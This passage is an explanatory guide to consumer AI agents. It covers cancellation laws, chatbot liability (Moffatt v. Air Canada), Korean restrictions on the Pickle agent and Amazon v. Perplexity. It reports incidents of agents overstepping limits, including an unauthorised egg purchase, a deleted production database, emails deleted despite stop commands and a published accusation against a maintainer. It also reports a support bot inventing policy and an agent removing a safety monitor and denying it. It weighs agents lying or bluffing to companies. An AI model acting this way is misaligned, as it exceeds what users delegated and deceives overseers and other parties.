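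The law has several gaps. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests sent by email, web form or voicemail, so an agent should use the chat or the phone. Free services, hospitals' communications about care and billing, and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are telephone and water services that comply with the state's service rules. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, so one 40-minute wait doesn't prove a violation, though a record of many such waits might.

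Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) mentions only the lower figure. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a few penalties would hardly matter. The penalties could add up if courts count each ignored customer as a separate violation, but the text is unclear on this. A customer's agent can help by recording when it asked for a human and when one arrived, and giving the customer the record to send to the state attorney general.

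The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) sums up the case for the bill by saying that these chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". It also cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Labour unions supported the bill, and bankers and technology companies opposed it. One industry group, InternetWorks, objected that the bill treats very different services alike. The objection is reasonable because the bill sets the same time limit for a marketplace and an airline, but companies can meet the limit fairly easily, since they have the option of offering an appointment the next day.

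### Europe

In the EU, people who buy something online can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, Directive 2023/2673 has required traders to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where the customer made the contract. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period. The customer enters or checks their name, the contract and a contact address, then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal. The trader must send an acknowledgement with the date and time.

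The company must refund the customer within 14 days of the withdrawal, though a seller of goods can wait until it gets them back or the buyer proves they were sent. Customers can't withdraw from some purchases, such as custom-made products, and those who asked for a service to start immediately may have to pay for the part they used. Once the 14-day withdrawal period ends, the withdrawal function no longer helps someone who is tired of a subscription. Customers with faulty goods have a different claim, because sellers in the EU are liable for at least two years for defects that were present at delivery. The seller must normally offer a repair or replacement first, and a refund if those fail.

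Since July 2022, section 312k of Germany's Civil Code has required companies that sell continuing contracts to consumers on a website to provide a cancellation button there. The button leads to a page where the customer identifies the contract and confirms the cancellation with a second button. The company must immediately confirm electronically when it received the notice and when the contract ends. In 2022 a court in Cologne barred a telecoms company from demanding a customer password during this process.

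If a company doesn't provide a proper cancellation button, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. The customer doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act, and an agent can check for the button in a few seconds. German law also limits how long standard terms can bind people. In most consumer service contracts made since March 2022, if the contract renews automatically after its first term, the customer must then be able to leave with no more than a month's notice.

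The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 will require subscription companies to provide reminders, cooling-off periods and a simple way to leave, which must be online for customers who joined online. The government has postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest, so an agent has to confirm that they have taken effect before citing them. Consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days. The Act's ban on unfair commercial practices has applied since April 2025, and the competition regulator can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

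The EU is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to address problems including dark patterns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The European Commission held a consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, so nobody can base a claim on the act yet.

### When the company's chatbot gets the rules wrong

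A company agent may promise something that the company's policy doesn't offer. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it also linked to a page where the airline stated that it didn't give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to give Moffatt the discount.

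The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as if it were a separate legal entity. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given false information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

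The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. Reliance may also be harder to show in other disputes. Moffatt bought the ticket because of the chatbot's answer, but a customer who is mistakenly promised a refund on a coat bought a month earlier may have lost nothing by believing the promise. A customer whose agent tricked a chatbot into promising a free flight would have an even weaker case, since the customer could hardly claim that it was reasonable to rely on that promise.

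Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chat, and consumers' agents should likewise save what companies' agents write. If a chatbot invents a cancellation fee, the customer doesn't owe it, because the chatbot's statement doesn't change the contract.

### Whether the rules cover a request made by an agent

Lawmakers wrote these rules with human customers in mind. None of the main ones explicitly allows or forbids requests that a consumer makes through an AI agent.

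| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Request made by a user's agent | Company agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCA | In force | Not mentioned; protects "a consumer" | Not mentioned, but a chatbot that blocks cancelling may mean the mechanism isn't "simple" |
| FTC click-to-cancel rule | Struck down in July 2025 | No legal effect | Would have banned compulsory chatbots for customers who hadn't used one to sign up |
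| Amazon Prime order | In force, for Amazon only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California automatic-renewal law | In force, amended in July 2025 | Not mentioned; the company may require a login | Not mentioned, but no step may obstruct or delay an online cancellation |
| California AB 1609 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Not mentioned; a "customer" is a natural person | May not pose as human; the company must offer a human on request |
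| EU withdrawal function | In force since June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not a substitute for the function |
| German cancellation button | In force since July 2022 | Not mentioned | Not a substitute for the button |
| UK subscription rules | Passed in 2024, start postponed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but unnecessary steps are banned |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | No legal effect | No legal effect |

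More general law fills part of the gap. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. A record of a transaction doesn't lose its legal effect just because such a program created or delivered it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. This should cover a cancellation notice that a customer told an agent to send. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice similarly treated declarations made through a computer system as those of the person or company using it.

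The company can still ask for evidence that the customer authorised the request, and it has good reason to if the caller could be a thief. Lawmakers could use California's privacy law as a model for handling these checks. It lets consumers appoint an "authorized agent" to request the deletion of their data, and lets companies check the authorisation. The cancellation laws have no such procedure. Whether a company can keep an agent off its website altogether is a separate legal dispute.

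AB 1609 is the hardest case because a company could argue that it owes the 15-minute effort only to a natural person who asks for it, not to software. The customer could respond that they are the one asking, through the agent. No court has had the chance to decide, so the safest approach is for the agent to name the customer it acts for and have that customer ready to join the call when a human answers.

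Some laws require an AI system to identify itself. The EU's AI Act has required this since August 2026 for systems that deal directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are AI. EU consumers who buy financial services online can also ask for a human when a company uses a chatbot. A California law from 2018 could apply to the consumer's agent or the company's, since it bans using a bot online to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to encourage a purchase or sale. Using a bot only to cancel a membership probably falls outside that law, but using one to haggle over the price of a new plan might not.

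### The same subscription in three places

Suppose three people subscribe to the same fitness app. Each joined through its website 14 months ago on an annual plan that costs $10 a month. The plan renewed two months ago for another year, leaving $100 in monthly payments. The terms allow cancellation only by phone, and there is no cancel button.

In Germany, the agent can write: "I am ending this contract today without notice under section 312k of the Civil Code, because your website has no cancellation button." The customer then owes nothing for the period after the cancellation. Even if the website had a proper button, the customer could leave with a month's notice and would owe about $10.

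In California, the agent can write, "I signed up online, so I am cancelling online today under section 17602 of the Business and Professions Code." The company can't insist on a phone call. It's less clear whether the company can still collect the remaining $100, because the right to stop automatic renewal online may not cancel a year that has already begun. The agent should check whether the company sent a reminder between 15 and 45 days before the renewal, as California requires for plans of a year or longer. If it didn't, the customer has a good argument against paying for the second year. From January, the customer will also be able to ask for a human under AB 1609 if the company has more than $500 million in revenue.

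The third person lives somewhere with no cancellation law and little enforcement of general consumer law. The agent first checks the sales page for a promise such as "cancel any time", which could override the stricter terms or at least embarrass the company. If there is none, the agent has to phone and rely on the contract: "Your terms let me cancel by phone, and I am cancelling now so that the plan ends on its next renewal date." It can ask the company to waive the remaining $100, but only as a favour. The call is still worth making because it prevents a third year at $120.

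## Setting the agent's instructions and limits

Once an agent works out what the company owes, the user still has to decide what to ask for. The Californian with the fitness app could fight for the remaining $100 or settle for not paying for a third year. An agent can explain that choice but shouldn't make it, because it depends on how much the user needs the money and how much trouble they will put up with. The user should choose before the agent contacts the company, since a live chat or call may leave no time to consult them. These decisions form a mandate, meaning the goals, permissions and limits that a user gives an agent for one task.

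### A mandate for a cancellation

Suppose a user wants to leave a gym that charges $45 a month and takes its next payment on 1 January. The mandate could read:

- Goal: cancel my membership before 1 January 2027 and get written confirmation.
- Second best: if the contract requires notice, take the earliest end date it allows and send me the clause.
- Offers: decline every discount, pause or credit.
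- Money: pay nothing and agree to no fees.
- Information: you may give my name, membership number and email address. Don't give my reasons for leaving, my health information or my bank details.
- Ask me if the gym wants more proof of identity, claims I owe money, or hasn't confirmed by 20 December.
- Conduct: say that you are an AI agent acting for me. Contact only the gym, tell it nothing false, and threaten nothing I haven't approved.

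If the mandate doesn't include a second-best outcome, an agent that can't reach the goal has to give up or improvise. The agent should keep that outcome to itself, because a gym that learns the customer would accept 31 January has little reason to agree to 31 December. This user is sure about leaving, so the mandate's line on offers to stay is short. Someone who would stay at the right price has to work out that price beforehand.

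An agent with access to a user's email and past conversations has far more information than a gym needs. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives an example from the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. If a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, the message should leave out the pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. The choice is less obvious with a gym, because a pregnancy might qualify the member for a free pause or an early exit, and only the user can decide whether to reveal it for that purpose.

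### "Sort out my phone bill"

Suppose a user's phone bill is normally $70, but a $60 roaming charge raises it to $130 this month. The user tells the agent to "sort out my phone bill", meaning the roaming charge. The agent asks for a lower bill, and the phone company offers $15 off each month in return for a 24-month contract with a $200 exit fee. The agent accepts and reports a saving of $360.

The user is moving abroad in three months. By then the discount will have saved $45, but canceling the plan will cost $200, so the user will be $155 worse off and still owe the roaming charge. Nobody lied, and the agent did nothing the instruction ruled out. The instruction "Get the $60 roaming charge removed and don't change my plan" would have prevented this.

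An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It advises the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 version says more about following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and that the model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

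An agent that asks about everything leaves the user with the hassle it was meant to remove. A rough rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is more than the user would pay to avoid the interruption. If the user would pay $5, a 10% chance of a $155 mistake justifies asking because the expected loss is $15.50, but a 10% chance of a $20 mistake doesn't because the expected loss is only $2. Agents should ask more readily before doing anything they can't undo, such as signing a contract or giving out a phone number.

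### When agents go beyond their instructions

Even a clear request doesn't always keep an agent within its limits. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They found that 261 incidents involved a "boundary violation", in which an agent reaches further or does more than users understood they had delegated. In 91 of those, the agent was working largely on its own. The study covers incidents that attracted attention, so its counts don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use.

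A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. An agent's instructions should therefore name the actions it may take as well as the goal. For example, a user who says "find me a cheaper plan" has not told the agent to switch plans.

In another case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent, whose task was to contribute code, then looked up information about the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. A consumer agent could do the same to a call-centre employee after a company refuses a refund, which is why the sample mandate limits it to contacting the gym.

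Written limits can also fail. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Limits that don't depend on the model are safer. For example, a payment card with a $20 cap blocks a $31 purchase even if the agent attempts it. The user also needs a way to cut off the card and the login without the agent's cooperation, since in another incident an agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. The agent's access should end when the task is finished.

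An agent's requests for approval protect its user less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny. An agent probably protects its user better by sending a few requests that include the exact commitment, such as "24 months at $55, with a $200 exit fee", than by sending a dozen that read "Continue?"

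### Whether the agent may lie or retaliate

A company that invents fees and leaves claims "under review" has little right to expect honesty from its customers. Those customers may badly need the money, and an honest agent may recover less of it when the company's agent is dishonest. This argument is much stronger for some tactics than for others.

An agent rarely needs to invent a rival's price, because it can look up real ones in minutes. If it falsely claims that a rival has offered the same broadband for $20 less, the company can ask for a link. Such a lie can be defended because companies often save their best prices for people who seem about to leave, so honest and loyal customers pay more. The lie only gets the customer a price that others already pay, and the company may be bluffing too when it calls an offer final.

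The lie also exposes the user to legal risk. In 1952 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had made up a higher offer from someone else. English law on fraud by false representation covers statements submitted to a machine, so lying to a chatbot can still count. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a lie over a $20 discount, but the company has the transcript and can close the account. Users may not know that their agent has lied. In 2022 DoNotPay demonstrated a chatbot that got $120 a year off an engineer's Comcast bill. DoNotPay's founder said the bot had exaggerated the internet outages, much as a customer would.

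A false claim of hardship is harder to defend. False claims use up money and staff time meant for people who can't pay. They also lead companies to demand payslips and bank statements from everyone, which is hardest on the people hardship schemes are for. In the United States, lying to a bank to change the terms of a loan can be a federal crime. The best argument for a false claim is that companies set arbitrary thresholds, and someone who is really struggling may miss one by a few dollars, but that customer can describe their true circumstances and ask for an exception.

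Posing as a human is easier to excuse, because some employees hang up on machines and the customer's right to a refund doesn't depend on who asks for it. A user with a severe stammer may have no good alternative to an agent. But disclosure rules in the EU and California already limit the practice, and an employee who has been fooled once may distrust the next caller with an unusual voice, even if that caller is a person using a speech device. Wang and colleagues count 88 incidents in which people didn't know that they were dealing with an AI or what its role was. In one, an AI support agent that called itself "Sam" told customers of the software company Cursor about a policy that didn't exist, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. It would be inconsistent for customers to object to this treatment and have their agents treat a company's staff the same way.

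Claiming to be the account holder is more dangerous, because thieves do it too, and the company can't tell that the agent has the user's consent. If the company gets used to synthetic voices answering security questions, it will either let more thieves into accounts or add checks for everyone. Entering the customer's name in an online form is different, because the name identifies the account rather than the person typing. On the phone, the agent can say that it is an AI calling for Maria Lopez and offer whatever proof of authority the company accepts.

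A company often takes a claim seriously because the customer threatens to complain to a regulator or go to court. The company can't easily tell which threats are empty, so an agent loses little by making one that the user doesn't intend to carry out. But this later hurts other customers, because it gives companies less reason to take threats seriously. Suppose that granting a refund costs the company $100, while a customer who carries out a threat costs it $300 in refunds, fees and staff time. The company saves money by granting the refunds if more than a third of threats are real. If 50 out of 100 are real, it pays all 100 customers. If agents add another 100 empty threats, only a quarter are real, and the company saves money by ignoring them all, including the 50 that customers would carry out.

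Some threats are also illegal. In California, threatening to accuse someone of a crime unless they pay can be extortion. The agent should warn the company only of steps the user has approved, such as filing a small claims case if the refund hasn't arrived by 15 December.

An agent could also stall in return, for instance by keeping an employee on the phone until a supervisor gives in. This would shift some of the hassle back to the company and might even persuade managers to simplify the process, but it would burden the employees who take the calls, not the managers. If a call normally lasts ten minutes, half an hour of pointless questions uses up time that could have gone to three other customers, and the employee may get the blame for the long call. Stalling a company's agent makes even less sense, since an extra hour of chat costs the company very little. The customer's deadline for returning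 the product may also pass while the agent stalls. Waiting on hold for two hours or repeating an unanswered question isn't stalling, because the agent is still trying to finish the task.

Companies lose messages, so a customer who has heard nothing for two weeks has good reason to write again. But if an agent sends twenty copies on the first day, staff have to match them up while other customers wait, and the company may treat them as spam or as an attempt to get the refund twice. If many users' agents did this at once, they could clog the queue. A follow-up that quotes the original case number has most of the benefit of a duplicate request and causes almost none of these problems.

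When a company acts in bad faith, the consumer's agent is justified in taking a tougher approach. It can stop trusting the company's statements, volunteer no information, ask for everything in writing and escalate sooner. It can do all of this without lying, and most of the extra work falls on the company that caused it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Many consumer agents run on models from a few developers, whose published rules also affect how an agent treats a company. OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency,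 human agency, and care. Honesty means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

Inventing a rival's offer fits badly with honesty and care. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and a user who orders a bluff has made their intent clear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An agent may therefore have some reason to follow an explicit order to bluff. Bluffing a company that is itself bluffing is still a difficult case. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't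 help with difficult cases.

Mowshowitz also describes two rules that are relevant to retaliation. The model should warn users about choices they may regret, such as sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them. It shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act, so an agent that isn't allowed to make a threat shouldn't have another agent make it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, addresses negotiation more directly. It asks Claude to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. Its honesty rule covers nearly everyone Claude deals with and rules out even white lies. Claude should keep the same core values when the other party is an AI, so it should also be honest with a company's agent. But Claude doesn't have to trust that agent or follow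 its instructions, and can treat it with suspicion if it becomes adversarial.

Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes part of Anthropic's reasoning, which is that people must be able to trust AIs as they become more capable and influential. A model that lies for millions of customers gives companies a reason to disbelieve all of them, whereas one customer's lie to a phone company damages only that person's reputation.

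Honesty in this sense still allows secrets. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* describes a case in which Claude must keep its instructions confidential. Claude can refuse to reveal them but shouldn't deny that they exist. Similarly, an agent can decline to disclose the highest price its user would pay but can't claim it is $40 when it is $60. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule never to "deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". A company's employee isn't the agent's user, so the general honesty rule matters more when the agent is talking to one.

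Neither company promises that its models always comply. Anthropic warns on its *Claude’s Constitution* page that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that, a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anyone who builds a consumer agent should therefore read a sample of its conversations and check its statements against the user's records.

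### Whose side the agent is on

An agent can follow its mandate honestly and still not try very hard. Its maker may earn money from the companies it deals with, through advertising, commissions or partnerships. Meta, for example, makes Muse and earns most of its revenue from advertisers, who probably include many companies that Muse's users want refunds from. This gives Meta a motive to make Muse go easy on them, though it isn't evidence that Muse does.

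Fees paid by users can also distort an agent's choices. Suppose an agent's maker takes 40% of the first year's savings on any bill the agent negotiates, but nothing for a cancellation. If the agent gets $15 a month off a $70 monthly subscription, the user saves $180 in the first year, and the maker takes $72 of that. A user who never uses the service would do better to cancel it and save $840, but the maker would earn nothing.

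Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes "agents that work for you" from agents that "work on you". Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, wants consumer agents to have a strong "duty of loyalty", under which they would put the user's interests ahead of the other party's, look after the user's data and protect the user from manipulation. Consumer Reports warns that agents under corporate control could steer people towards higher-margin products, hidden fees or bad contracts while seeming helpful. The essay says loyalty will require a combination of legal, technical and design guarantees, but it doesn't specify them. Consumer Reports also works with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab on the Loyal Agents project.

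AI developers' rules offer consumers limited protection. In OpenAI's hierarchy, an app builder's instructions outrank those of the app's users, within limits that OpenAI sets. The 2025 Model Spec acknowledges that businesses and users may have different goals. It gives businesses broad latitude on the theory that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That works if users notice the restrictions, but a user whose agent gives up on a $60 claim after one refusal can't easily tell whether the claim was hopeless or the agent was disloyal.

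The same model may work for both sides. Anthropic's constitution mentions a negotiation in which Claude represents one person and another instance of Claude may represent the other. Both agents can still be loyal, just as two lawyers from the same university can be, but their developer has paying customers on both sides.

An outside tester can check an agent for disloyalty by giving it matched cases, such as 50 refund claims against companies that pay its maker and 50 equally strong claims against companies that don't. If the agent drops claims against the paying companies sooner or accepts smaller offers from them, it may be favoring them. Before choosing an agent, a user can at least find out who pays its maker.

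Even a loyal agent may be less capable than its maker claims. DoNotPay, whose chatbot negotiated the Comcast bill, sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused it of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and of not employing lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. The company settled without admitting liability. The final order, from February 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

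The case concerned advertising claims, so it doesn't show that DoNotPay's service was useless. But the principle extends easily to a maker that advertises an agent as able to win refunds or lower bills. A few screenshots from happy customers wouldn't prove that it can. Better evidence would be the number of claims the agent took on, the share it won, and how often similar customers won on their own.

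## Getting the company to deal with the agent

A company can defeat even a well-instructed agent by refusing to talk to it. This takes less effort than building a maze of cancellation pages, since an employee can hang up and a website can return an error. But some refusals have good reasons behind them. A company can fairly ask three things about anyone who claims to act for a customer:

- Is this an AI agent? Staff may need to handle the call differently, and fraudsters use synthetic voices too.
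- Whom does it act for? The company has a duty to keep other people away from the customer's account.
- What may it do? A customer who sent an agent to ask about a bill may not want it to change the plan.

An agent can easily answer all three at the start of a call. The harder problem is proving that the answers are true.

### South Korea's phone companies and Pickle

Pickle, an agent app from a Silicon Valley startup with Korean founders, reached South Korea in October 2026 and had about 400,000 monthly users some 40 days later. It uses websites and makes phone calls. 박 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] “AI 비서인데요”…모두의 AI 출시 전 등장한 에이전트 피클* describes Pickle calling a Seoul restaurant and introducing itself as an AI assistant at the start of the call.

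*이통3사·네이버, AI 에이전트 고객센터 대리 상담 제한* (정, 2026) reports that the country's three mobile carriers, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, and the internet company Naver restricted such calls to their customer service lines in November. When an agent calls SK Telecom, the employee checks the account holder's contact number, tells the agent that the company will contact the customer directly, and ends the call. An employee then phones the account holder to deal with the request. KT, LG Uplus and Naver also decline to handle customers' cases with an agent.

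The companies gave three main reasons. First, they have to verify the customer's identity, and they can't tell whether the customer authorised the agent or how far that authority goes. Second, it is unclear whether the law recognises an AI agent as a representative. Third, some agents repeat questions or ask unnecessary ones, which keeps other callers waiting.

According to 안 (2026), in *고객님, AI세요?*, the companies still answer some general questions that need no identity check, so an agent might learn the price of a plan but be unable to switch to it. For some tasks, the carriers accept human representatives who bring documents such as a power of attorney and identification, but they have no equivalent procedure for software. They also say there is no uniform answer under current law to who is liable if an agent cancels the wrong service.

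The identity argument is strong because someone who takes over a phone number can often receive the codes that protect the owner's bank account. SK Telecom's callback is a reasonable response if the employee dials the number in the company's records and not one the agent supplies. The agent can still do the waiting. But the callback puts the customer back on the phone, where an employee can make a retention offer, and a deaf customer may not be able to take the call. 이데일리's *통신사·네이버는 상담 제한…장애인 눈·귀 된 AI 비서 ‘피클’의 역설* (2026) points out that some disabled people rely on Pickle as their eyes and ears.

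The complaint about repetitive agents is a weaker reason to refuse all of them, since a company could end only the calls that become repetitive. The carriers also have commercial interests here. *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, are about to launch their own agents with government support. SK Telecom's agent will make phone calls for its users, so the company will soon need other businesses to accept the kind of call that it restricts. This doesn't show that the security concerns are a pretext.

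Other companies went further in early December. Naver barred Pickle from linking to its users' accounts. IANS's *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows in S. Korea* reports that the fashion retailer Musinsa announced it would block automated systems from its services, including customer service enquiries. According to 서's *피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워* (2026), the online retailer Coupang will admit only agents it has approved in advance. Musinsa and the railway operator Korail also argued that agents could give their users an unfair advantage in buying limited-edition goods or train tickets.

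The government is reviewing the law but has not changed it. On 25 November the science ministry's head of AI policy, Eom Yeol, said officials were considering how to define and regulate agents under the country's AI Basic Act. *'피클'이 촉발한 AI 비서 규율 논의…정부, 법 개정 만지작* (이, 2026) quotes two law professors who doubt this will be enough. Yoon Hye-sun of Hanyang University thinks even defining an agent is difficult. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points to a United Nations model law from 2024, which treats AI as a tool and attributes the legal effects of automated contracts to its user. The model law would give the carriers a starting point on liability, but it binds nobody until a country adopts it, and it leaves consumer protection to each country.

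On 4 December the ministry brought together agent makers, platforms and carriers. According to *AI에이전트 시대 열린다...정부·업계, 협력 방안 논의* (홍, 2026), they agreed that it was too early for new regulation and that companies should look for solutions together. The ministry plans to continue the group as a standing council.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main legal dispute in the United States over excluding agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which has an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of disguising the Assistant's visits as ordinary browsing and of continuing them after Amazon had told it to stop.

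Amazon relies on two laws against hacking. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The other claim uses a similar California law. The courts have ruled as follows:

- In March 2026 the district court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts while the case continued.
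- On 4 August a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction and sent the case back. It wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".
- On 10 September the appeals court rejected Amazon's next attempt to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

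The August ruling depends on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions, which the judges did not consider the same as entering Amazon's servers.

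Amazon has continued the case by filing an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. A finding that Comet does not work as Perplexity described could weaken the August ruling. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the new complaint.

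The ruling may not protect agents that run in the cloud, such as Muse and Dots, because their makers' computers load the pages. These agents seem closer than Comet to Power Ventures, a company that the same appeals court held liable in 2016 for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given the company permission.

The ruling makes it harder for Amazon to use hacking laws against Perplexity, but even Comet has no right to access Amazon's site. Amazon can still try to block the Assistant by technical means or forbid it in its terms of service.

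### Terms of service and bot detection

Many companies ban "robots" or other automated access in their terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. A company will rarely sue a customer for sending an agent, because one visit causes little measurable damage. It is much more likely to close the account, and the customer may then lose store credit or purchased films. An agent should therefore check the terms before it logs in and warn the user about any ban. A ban doesn't remove a statutory right to cancel, but the customer may have to press the cancel button themselves.

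Websites enforce these bans with bot detection, which typically combines several kinds of evidence:

1. The connection. Requests from a data centre look more suspicious than requests from a home.
2. The browser. A site can read details such as its version, fonts and screen size, and some automated browsers announce themselves or give inconsistent answers.
3. The behaviour. Software may load pages faster than a person could read them or click the exact centre of every button.
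4. A challenge, such as a picture puzzle or a code sent to the customer's phone, if the other evidence is doubtful.

The site combines these signals into a score and then admits, slows, challenges or blocks the visitor. Mistakes are common in both directions. An agent that works through the user's own browser can pass as the user, while a person who uses privacy software or a screen reader may have to solve several puzzles.

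An agent can fail on a site that never meant to keep agents out. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) tested how well AI systems could describe and reach government services in 166 countries. Chatbots answered questions about 20 services, while agents tried to reach one, usually the page for obtaining a birth certificate. In every country the chatbots scored higher than the agents' average, though the size of the gap means little because the two scales measure different things. The study shows that ordinary design choices, such as unstable web addresses, can stop an agent as effectively as a deliberate block. Jordan and colleagues also note that when a site blocks an agent, the user learns only that the task wasn't completed. An agent should therefore report whether the site refused it or it couldn't find the page.

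### How an agent can prove its authority

Agents could answer the company's three questions with technology that mostly exists already. The first piece is a signed identity, which proves who runs the agent. It works like this:

1. The agent's maker creates two linked cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, it attaches a signature made with the secret key. The signature covers the address of the site and expires after a short time.
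3. The site uses the published key to check the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid one without the secret key, and a stolen signature doesn't work on other sites or after it expires.

This method, called Web Bot Auth, is already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. But OpenAI's signature proves only that a request came from OpenAI, not that a particular customer sent the agent. Signing requests also makes honest agents easier to block.

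To show whom it acts for and what it may do, an agent needs a delegated credential. The usual standard is OAuth, which people already use when they let one app read the calendar in another. For the gym cancellation, it could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the user to the gym's own login page, so it never sees the password.
2. The gym shows the user what the agent is asking for, such as "cancel membership 4471".
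3. If the user approves, the gym gives the agent a token, a digital pass that works only for that action and expires on a set date.
4. The gym's system checks the token when the agent uses it and records that an agent acted for this customer. The user can withdraw the token at any time.

This would meet most of the Korean carriers' objections, because the company itself verifies the customer and knows the limits of the agent's authority. OAuth is common for email, calendars and banking, but it works only if the company offers the relevant permission. Few consumer companies seem to offer one for cancelling or claiming refunds, and a company that profits when customers don't act has little reason to add one. Banks, by contrast, are required by EU rules to let licensed outside services see an account or start a payment when the customer consents.

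Payment networks have moved faster because they earn money when agents buy things. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a substitute card number that works only within the limits its user has approved. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognize it as an approved agent visiting to browse or buy. Both companies reported live purchases by agents in 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, adds a signed record of the user's instructions, such as "running shoes, under $100", so that the shop and the bank can later check the purchase against them.

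These protocols would help in a dispute about whether the customer authorised a purchase, but none gives an agent a way to cancel a gym membership.

### Authorised agents in California privacy law

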